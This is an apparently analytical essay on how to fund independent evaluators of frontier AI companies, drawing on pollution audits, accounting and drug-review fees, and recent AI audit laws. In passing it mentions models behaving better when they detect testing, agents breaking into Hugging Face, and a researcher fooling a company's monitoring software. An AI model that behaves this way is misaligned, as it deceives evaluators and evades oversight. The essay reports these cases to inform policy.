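Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The effect was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimate by a third to a half. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before.

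Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit faced little risk of a serious penalty, even if an auditor reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

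### How much of the improvement came from pooling

Nobody can say how much pooling achieved by itself, because the treated plants got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that a central pool without random assignment would still have let plants shop for lenient auditors. Without repeat measurements, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee and kept inventing results. Pooling was probably a necessary part of the package, but it would have achieved little alone.

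The evidence for the accuracy bonuses is better. When the bonuses started in 2010, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because all the treated plants' auditors became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

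The central pool also differed from the one Anthropic has asked for. The researchers raised the money for the study, so the plants had no contributions to withhold. The experiment therefore shows that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them, but it did not test a fund that depends on those companies for money.

An AI evaluation fund could copy most of the package. A second evaluator can easily check a virology test by repeating it and comparing the model's scores. A judgement about whether AI agents could escape human control is much harder to check, because two careful evaluators may disagree and neither can measure the true answer as an engineer measures sulphur dioxide. Paying evaluators to agree on such questions would only encourage each to guess what the other will say.

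Random assignment also needs several qualified evaluators, and there are few in AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works. Longer assignments would suit embedded evaluation, since evaluators who had to learn a new company's systems every few months would find much less.

### How contributors could capture a fund

Suppose six companies each pay $10 million a year into a fund. If one of them objects to a report on its model and leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its budget, whereas an evaluator that the company paid directly might lose all its funding. The fund can also spread the loss over all the evaluators it hires, so the one that wrote the report has much less reason to soften it.

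The fund offers much less protection if a finding embarrasses all six companies, such as evidence that every member's model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The companies could then jointly threaten to withdraw the whole $60 million, and the evaluators would have no other large client. This is less likely when a report criticises only one company, because its five rivals may welcome the criticism.

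If the companies filled the evaluator's board, they could influence the evaluator without threatening its budget, because the board would approve the budget and appoint the director. They already oversee the AI Safety Fund through a board of their own employees. Board members from outside the companies would help, but only if the companies could not remove them after an unwelcome report.

Narrowing the fund's remit would be harder for outsiders to notice. A fund that is allowed to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, but not to examine how companies use AI internally, could publish accurate reports for years and miss the main danger. Kalkar and colleagues object to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They argue that this emphasis puts the developers'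 concerns ahead of more common harms.

However, a narrow remit can be a sensible way to use scarce evaluators. A remit that the companies can change is more worrying, especially if they can change it after evaluators have started an investigation.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Paying a body in advance can partly protect its independence from its funder. Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep content. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back what it has paid in. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust initially received $130 million over six years. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, which no one can end early without the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms.

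These arrangements make it hard for Meta to punish anyone for a particular decision. But the board still depends on Meta for periodic top-ups, so the protection weakens as its balance falls. A board with five years of money left can largely ignore its funder's displeasure, but this becomes harder when it has only six months left and must soon ask for more.

AI companies could reduce this problem by topping up a trust every year so that it always held enough for the next four years. If a company stopped paying, the trustees would have that long to replace its share. Having six contributors, rather than one as Meta's board does, would also help. But the companies could still all stop paying and let the money run out, and a trust would not make them show evaluators their records.

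### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Even an evaluator that takes no company money, such as METR, depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

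In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which Reuters reported as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

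Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

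Reuters reported that Anthropic's other evaluators had more limited access and publication rights than METR. Those evaluators presumably include Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic pays. If so, Faculty has less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no money from Anthropic. This may be because METR has worked with Anthropic for longer, but Faculty's reports deserve less weight until it has similar rights.

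The tiers also give evaluators something to lose. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio had finished reviewing part of a risk report. Even if Anthropic only wants to see whether SecureBio can keep information confidential, SecureBio can hardly forget that the company it is reviewing will make that decision. The same would be true if a pooled fund paid for the review.

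### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

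Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published if it had worked with them before, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

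The sources were anonymous, and the talks moved quickly. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, it can use such a clause to suppress a finding without claiming a veto.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the platform, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of records of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

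OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited the report. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got.

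It was good of them to disclose this, and the changes may have been harmless. But the worry would have been just as strong if a pooled fund had paid for the investigation. It would go away only if OpenAI had to let investigators in after the next incident, whatever they wrote about this one.

### Trade secrets and security

The companies have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Reuters reported that they fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and an evaluator who knows how a model's safeguards fail could accidentally help an attacker. But the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

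One measure under discussion would have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. This would make leaks less likely but make it hard for staff to speak freely. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

The companies are also discussing whether to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A shared evaluation body could comply with this rule if it applied to individuals, by keeping a separate team for each company. If the rule applied to whole organisations, a shared body of embedded evaluators would be impossible.

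Evaluators can offer companies other protections. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few METR staff may see.

An evaluator can also check redactions on the public's behalf. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether its model might sabotage people's work, and METR assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. This helps readers who trust METR, although they still can't examine the redacted material themselves.

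Kalkar and colleagues propose having an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access and letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain less by withholding records. Customers might reasonably treat such a report as a bad sign, particularly if the company's rivals had readily provided the same kinds of records.

### Accenture and the researchers' letter

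On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and their number later passed 200. According to The Straits Times, the letter set three minimum conditions for an evaluation organisation:

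- Frontier companies should not own or govern it.
- It should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The letter also called for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

Accenture's work on Claude products seems to break the condition on an evaluator's other business, and Accenture may sell less if Faculty finds something alarming. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. Accenture could keep its evaluators and salespeople apart, but both groups would still work for the same shareholders.

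The letter's conditions allow direct payment as long as the fee does not depend on what the evaluator finds. This seems too permissive, because a company can pay a fixed fee in full and then hire a different evaluator the next year. Clients reward leniency this way without putting it in a contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, and they urge research into other ways of paying them.

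The letter is stricter about control. A pooled fund would fail the condition on governance if member companies filled its board, even if the fund employed its own evaluators and no company paid them directly. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could have the same problem if the three companies govern it and it tests their models.

### Evaluators who take no company money

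An evaluator funded by donations still depends on its donors, who can lose interest or disapprove of a finding. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR, a well-known evaluator, recently raised plenty of money, but smaller organisations may depend on a single donor.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Other officials distrusted evaluators linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

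These complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator close to Anthropic's staff might go easy on Anthropic, while one that badly wants AI to slow down might exaggerate the danger. METR has published some unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including how easily a METR researcher fooled the company's monitoring software. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because an evaluator with a reputation to protect would publish a few such findings even if it favoured the company.

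METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. These measures address the criticism about money better than the one about friendships. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Barnes, its chief executive, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

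A pooled fund would hire from the same small circle of experts. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but might discourage people from becoming evaluators.

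The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while METR's staff have desks inside Anthropic and may make friends there. A fund could pay evaluators from a different background, such as staff at a government institute, to repeat a random share of METR's tests. This would reveal both favouritism and exaggeration in tests that produce a score.

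## Compulsory levies and proposals for an AI evaluation fund

An evaluator that follows every rule against favouritism can still lose its budget if its funders decide to stop paying. A levy removes that threat by legally obliging companies to pay. It also stops each company from holding back in the hope that the others will pay. But much of the companies' power over the evaluator passes to whoever sets the levy and approves the spending.

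### Accounting before and after 2002

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that American companies follow when they report their profits. Until 2002, its money came from sales of its publications and donations from accounting firms, companies and others with an interest in the rules.

Some donors hoped to get something back. In 2001 the energy company Enron considered giving $500,000 over five years to FASB's international counterpart. A partner at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, asked in an email whether the money would bring better access to the people who ran the organization. A Senate committee published the email after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

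The supervision of auditors also depended on the auditors' goodwill. The accounting profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw auditors. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wanted the board to check whether the big accounting firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. The profession's trade body told the board it would not pay for the reviews.

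The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced both arrangements. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and funded both the PCAOB and FASB through an annual fee on publicly traded companies.

FASB's two attempts to change the accounting for stock options allow a rough comparison of how it handled opposition before and after it stopped needing donations. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as a cost, which would have reduced the profits many of them reported. Companies objected, the Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9, and FASB backed down. It tried again in 2004, after its funding had changed. The House voted 312 to 111 to restrict the rule, but FASB adopted it.

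The fee was probably not the main reason for the different outcome. Accounting scandals had discredited the objectors by 2004, hundreds of companies were already counting options voluntarily, and the Senate never passed the House's bill. The decisive threat in 1994 also came from Congress. A levy protects a body from direct pressure by its contributors, but they can still lobby politicians to put pressure on it.

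### The audit regulator's fee

The PCAOB divides its bill in proportion to stock market value:

Feeᵢ = F × Mᵢ / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

F is the total that the PCAOB needs from listed companies, Mᵢ is the average market value of company i over a year, and n is the number of companies that pay. Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing, and investment funds count at a tenth of their value. In round numbers, if F is $350 million and all the companies together are worth $70 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion pays $5 million. Brokers and dealers in securities have paid a separate share since a 2010 law extended the PCAOB's work to their auditors.

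A company could reduce this fee only by becoming less valuable, which its managers have good reason to avoid. It also can't withhold payment for long, because an accounting firm normally may not give a clean audit opinion to a company with an overdue fee.

The PCAOB proposes its own budget, which was about $400 million for 2025, and the SEC has to approve both the budget and the fee every year.

The fee pays for the people who inspect the auditors and write the rules, not for the audits themselves. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, although Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. An AI levy on the same model would fund the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, and Anthropic could keep paying Accenture.

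There is some evidence that these inspections work. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the PCAOB's inspectors in with those in countries that did not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, and the study tested inspection, not the fee. Still, it has a comparison group, which the evidence on nuclear inspections lacks.

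### Drug-review fees

Pharmaceutical companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their new drugs since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Reviews had been slow, and the companies accepted fees in exchange for more staff and target dates for reviews. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and companies also paid an annual fee for approved products.

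Under the law, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level, so that the companies' money adds to taxpayers' money and does not simply replace it.

The typical approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that extra staff explained the improvement and that the source of the money made no difference, which suggests that taxpayer funding could have sped up reviews just as much.

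The effect on safety is harder to establish. The General Accounting Office found that about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs are withdrawn that two or three cases could account for the difference.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need a severe new warning, perhaps because reviewers had hurried. FDA staff replied that data errors had produced the result, but Carpenter and colleagues maintained that it still held after they corrected the data.

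Faster reviews may have let through some dangerous drugs, but they also brought useful drugs to patients sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that were withdrawn. Those figures depend on how much good an average new drug does, but the gap between the years saved and lost is wide.

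Deadlines look like a bigger danger than company money itself, but the companies got the deadlines in exchange for paying fees. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. At first the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after they went on sale, but Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002 and 2007. The companies thus influenced how the agency used its time, even though they could not buy a favorable decision on a drug.

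Drug companies also want the FDA to have enough reviewers, because they cannot sell a drug without its approval. Frontier AI companies can release a model without any evaluator's approval, so they would get less from a levy than drug companies do and would probably resist it more.

### What AI laws require

US lawmakers have started to require outside audits of frontier companies without requiring the companies to pay into anything together.

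| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with designation rules due by 2028 | Bill in a House committee |
| Duty to be evaluated | Annual audit | None | Annual audit, plus a report at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The company that wants an assessment | The developer, from licensed evaluators for the six-monthly reports |
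| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company | The developer, presumably for the six-monthly reports too |
| Common fund | No | No | No |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether it has followed that plan and met the law's other requirements.

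The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favourable report, but it can still replace an auditor that wrote an unfavourable one.

Violating the Illinois law can bring a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines of this size might make a company buy an audit, but they would not make it pay a $50 million levy.

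California's law lets evaluators apply for official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they might do so because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from their AI, though the audit does not settle the case.

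The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes furthest. A developer must hire an annual auditor if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer that reaches $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an IVO licensed by an official in the Commerce Department. The IVO sends its reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials see them.

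The bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict even though their clients hire them. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An IVO's other incentives to be strict are weaker. Almost nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe it failed to foresee, since the bill allows only claims of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

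The only fee in the FRONTIER Act pays for a register of developers. The June draft it was based on would have given the government's testing centre the fees from licensing IVOs on top of its $100 million a year, according to Roll Call. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill now authorises no money for the official who would write the rules and license the evaluators.

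The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*) in September, when its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

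Frontier companies have supported some of these duties. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A company that already pays evaluators loses little from such a law, which also makes its rivals pay for evaluators.

A duty to be audited could make a common fund more attractive, because firms would have to pay for an audit even if they didn't join. Suppose the law makes each of six firms buy its own $20 million audit, and a shared body could do the same work for $100 million. Splitting that cost equally would save each firm about $3.3 million. A careless company might still prefer to pay more for its own audit, because it could then choose the auditor.

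### A percentage of capital spending

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (investment in lasting assets such as data centres and chips) into a common fund. In July 2025 they estimated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compared to the average fee a large US company pays its financial auditors.

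The same percentage would raise much more now. These are the spending plans that three companies announced early in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | 0.05% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | About $100 million |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $88 million to $93 million |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $58 million to $68 million |

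Together they would pay about $250 million a year, roughly 20 times what the AI Safety Fund has had since 2023. These figures are upper limits, because the companies also spend money on warehouses and ordinary data centres. If only half the spending counted, the three companies would still pay $125 million. A rate of 0.02% on all the spending would raise $100 million.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be run by an independent nonprofit and would choose the assessors, pay them, and rotate them after a set period. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The plan is voluntary, so companies could still wait for each other to pay. The Forum has since taken over the AI Safety Fund from its independent administrator, a discouraging precedent.

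### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay in advance. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which evaluators are qualified. A fund administrator would sit under that body but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators could take part. The administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

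The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the regular evaluations.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, investigations after incidents and checks that a company has fixed a problem. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
3. Shared methods and new entrants covers reusable tests, training and proficiency exams for evaluators.
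4. Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings from many evaluations.
5. Administration and oversight covers security, appeals, financial audits and the assignment of work.

The accounts address several problems. Because the money for repeat tests would already be in the reserve, a company that wanted to stop one would have to challenge the whole fund. The reserve could also pay for unannounced repeat measurements, like those that kept pollution auditors in Gujarat honest. Grants for methods would pay for public goods that companies tend to underfund, and training would ease the shortage of evaluators.

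Kalkar and colleagues do not say how large the fund should be or how to divide it among the accounts. The division matters because regular evaluations have deadlines but work on new methods does not, so an administrator short of money would be tempted to keep the evaluations going and postpone the work on methods year after year. The law could prevent this by reserving a minimum share of the fund for that work.

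The fund would pay evaluators for finishing agreed stages of the work, never for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The proposal goes much further than Sarbanes-Oxley, because companies would no longer choose their evaluator or control the money.

### Payment by insurers or regulators

An insurer that covers AI accidents loses money when an evaluator is too lenient, so it has a reason to hire a strict one. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that independent verification would let a market for such insurance develop. Insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so someone else would have to pay for the first evaluations before insurers could take over the funding. Freedman campaigns for independent verification organisations and might be expected to favour this view, but it is hard to see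 how an insurer could set a price without independent evidence of the risks.

Insurers would also pay too little for evaluations that prevent the worst accidents, because their policies cap what they owe. Suppose a policy covers losses of up to $1 billion, and an evaluation reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The evaluation is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require coverage for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies. This would increase demand for insurance, but policies would still cap payouts.

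A regulator could also choose the evaluator and make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm always pays. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could similarly demand an extra assessment after a serious incident or a large change to a model. Such reviews suit a company already under suspicion. They do not produce test methods, and a regulator that orders them only after an incident will learn little about models that have not yet caused one.

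### Dividing a $100 million budget

A law that creates a fund also needs a contribution rule, the formula that sets each firm's share. The earlier example of six invented firms illustrates why this choice matters. The firms value evaluation in the proportions 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5. Without an agreement, firm A pays for a $30 million body and the others pay nothing, although the efficient budget is $100 million.

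Each firm's benefit in millions of dollars is its figure times the natural logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget from $30 million to $100 million therefore increases a firm's benefit by its figure times ln(100/30), which is about 1.204. A gains $36.1 million and F gains $6.0 million. A firm is better off if its gain exceeds the increase in its payment.

| Firm | Extra benefit | Payment, equal shares | Net change, equal shares | Payment, proportional shares | Net change, proportional shares |
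|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $36.1 million | $16.7 million | +$49.5 million | $30 million | +$36.1 million |
| B | $30.1 million | $16.7 million | +$13.4 million | $25 million | +$5.1 million |
| C | $24.1 million | $16.7 million | +$7.4 million | $20 million | +$4.1 million |
| D | $12.0 million | $16.7 million | −$4.6 million | $10 million | +$2.0 million |
| E | $12.0 million | $16.7 million | −$4.6 million | $10 million | +$2.0 million |
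| F | $6.0 million | $16.7 million | −$10.6 million | $5 million | +$1.0 million |

Both rules produce the same total gain of about $50 million. With equal shares, A's bill falls from $30 million to $16.7 million while its benefit rises. D, E and F would be better off with no agreement, so they would refuse to join a voluntary fund. A law could force them to pay, but they would have good reason to lobby for its repeal.

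When payments are proportional to benefits, all six firms gain. The gains are very uneven because A was already paying $30 million and gets a much larger body for the same money. The other five gain only about 20 cents for each dollar they pay, so a small overcharge would leave them worse off. B loses if it pays more than $30.1 million, and F loses if it pays more than $6.0 million. A would still gain at any payment below $66.1 million. If lawmakers have to guess, they should err towards charging the largest beneficiary too much.

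### What to measure

Since companies have a reason to understate what evaluation is worth to them, the rule has to use something that an outsider can check.

| Basis for the levy | Main distortion | How a company could reduce its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Charges for unrelated business, such as advertising | Include AI free with another product |
| Capital spending | Misses rented computers | Lease data centres instead of building them |
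| Computing power used for training | Misses risks that depend on how a company uses a model | Copy abilities from an existing model, or train through a partner abroad |
| Models released | Charges large and small companies alike | Call a new model an update, or keep it for internal use |

Each model release creates work for evaluators, so it seems fair to set each firm's share by the number of models it releases. But if all six firms release models at the same pace, this rule produces equal shares, which make D, E and F worse off. It would also reward a firm for keeping its most capable model internal, where outsiders know least about it.

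Basing the levy on total revenue could be even worse. Suppose F is a small AI developer inside a large advertising business, with 15% of the group's revenue but 5% of the benefit. It would pay $15 million for $6 million of extra benefit. Counting only AI revenue would help, but Google would have to report how much of its search income comes from AI, and its figure would be hard to disprove.

Koivula and Tlaie's measure, capital spending, may charge the company that owns a data centre rather than the one that rents it. If B builds data centres and rents some of them to D, B might pay $35 million and D nothing. B would then be about $5 million worse off than without the fund. This matters in practice because Anthropic relies on huge deals for computing power, which a critic puts at $500 billion. A 0.05% levy would raise $250 million from those deals over their lifetime if rent counted, but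 possibly very little if only Anthropic's own buildings and chips counted.

A levy on the computing power used for training would be tied more closely to what makes a model dangerous, and developers already have to count that computing to know whether the new laws apply to them. Illinois also counts computing used in later training, which stops companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But computing operations get cheaper every year, and the levy would give companies a small reason to improve their models in other ways.

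The best basis for a levy is probably the FRONTIER Act's "AI-related development expenditures", which cover what a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however its accounts record it. Rented computers and researchers' pay should both count, but spending on an advertising business would not. The bill uses this figure only to decide which companies it covers, but a fund could also use it to set each company's share.

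Companies could still game the definition, for instance by recording research as customer support or by paying a chip supplier in shares at a doubtful price. Financial auditors are used to looking for such tricks. The definition also makes a company that spends more on evaluation pay a slightly higher levy. At 0.05%, the extra charge on Anthropic's planned $1 billion would be $500,000, too little to discourage anyone.

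Spending is an inexact measure of benefit, since a reckless company may spend heavily on development and place little value on evaluation. But such a company also creates more risk for everyone else, so charging it more seems reasonable even if it ends up worse off. Kalkar and colleagues cite the economic argument that people who carry out a risky activity know most about the risk yet may invest too little in understanding or reducing it.

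A fund could also charge separately for work on a company's own models, as the FDA charges for each application, and divide the cost of shared methods according to development spending. The separate charge would discourage companies from asking for unnecessary tests. But if $40 million of the budget came from equal testing charges, F would pay $9.7 million in total, above its limit of $6.0 million. The separate charge makes sense only if a company gets enough private value from its own report to cover the difference.

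### Small companies

A levy could protect the leading companies by making them more expensive to challenge. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter of the bill who argues that tying it to substantial development spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

A proportional levy would add little to a newcomer's costs. The smallest developer that the bill requires to have an annual audit spends $1 billion over three years, and 0.05% of its average annual spending is about $167,000. If it had to buy its own audit for, say, $5 million, that would be 1.5% of its annual spending. The same audit would be 0.01% for a rival that spends $50 billion a year. The objection about entry barriers therefore applies more strongly to the audit duties that states are adopting than to a common fund.

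A smaller problem with thresholds is that a company would suddenly owe $500,000 when its spending passed $1 billion a year, if the levy applied to all of that spending. Charging only for spending above the threshold avoids this jump. Officials should also be able to lower the threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to build, but the FRONTIER Act would allow them only to raise it.

### Political control

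A compulsory fee does not make a body safe from politicians, as the PCAOB's history shows. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made it hard for the SEC to remove the board's members. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, but the PCAOB's chair resigned in July at the request of the SEC's new chair.

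An AI fund could be more exposed to political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses and supervises evaluators, without a Senate vote. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could threaten its licence, and one that wanted to help a favoured company could assign it a more lenient evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues separate the administrator from the body that judges evaluators, and suggest it may be wise to shield that body from political shifts and government salary caps. Fixed terms for board members would also help, if courts allow them. The law could also set the levy rate, so that officials could not withhold the fund's money by refusing to approve a budget. Congress could still change the law, but it would have to do so by public vote.

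This is a serious drawback of a compulsory levy, but control by companies is not obviously better than control by officials. Frontier companies can already choose an evaluator, limit its access and decline to renew its contract without giving anyone a reason. Under a levy, officials would at least have to act in public.

### Slow budgets

The PCAOB plans its spending a year ahead, and Congress renews drug-review fees only every five years. But leading AI companies release a model about every two months. A fund that had to request money each time a model behaved unexpectedly would always receive it late.

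A percentage levy partly solves this, because its revenue grows with the industry without a new decision. The revenue also shrinks when companies cut their spending, which may be when they dismiss safety staff and most need outside scrutiny. The protected reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose could cover the shortfall if the fund saves in good years. If annual income fell from $100 million to $70 million, a reserve of $60 million would keep the budget steady for two years.

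Companies may offer to accept a levy in exchange for guaranteed testing times, as drug companies did. A fixed schedule helps both sides plan, but an evaluator who has to finish in ten days will report only what they could find in that time. A fund could safely promise a start date, but if it promised a finish date, it would need a rule that lets evaluators report that they had too little time to reach a conclusion.

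### Paying for standards that do not exist yet

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no settled standards of that kind. Kalkar and colleagues add that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

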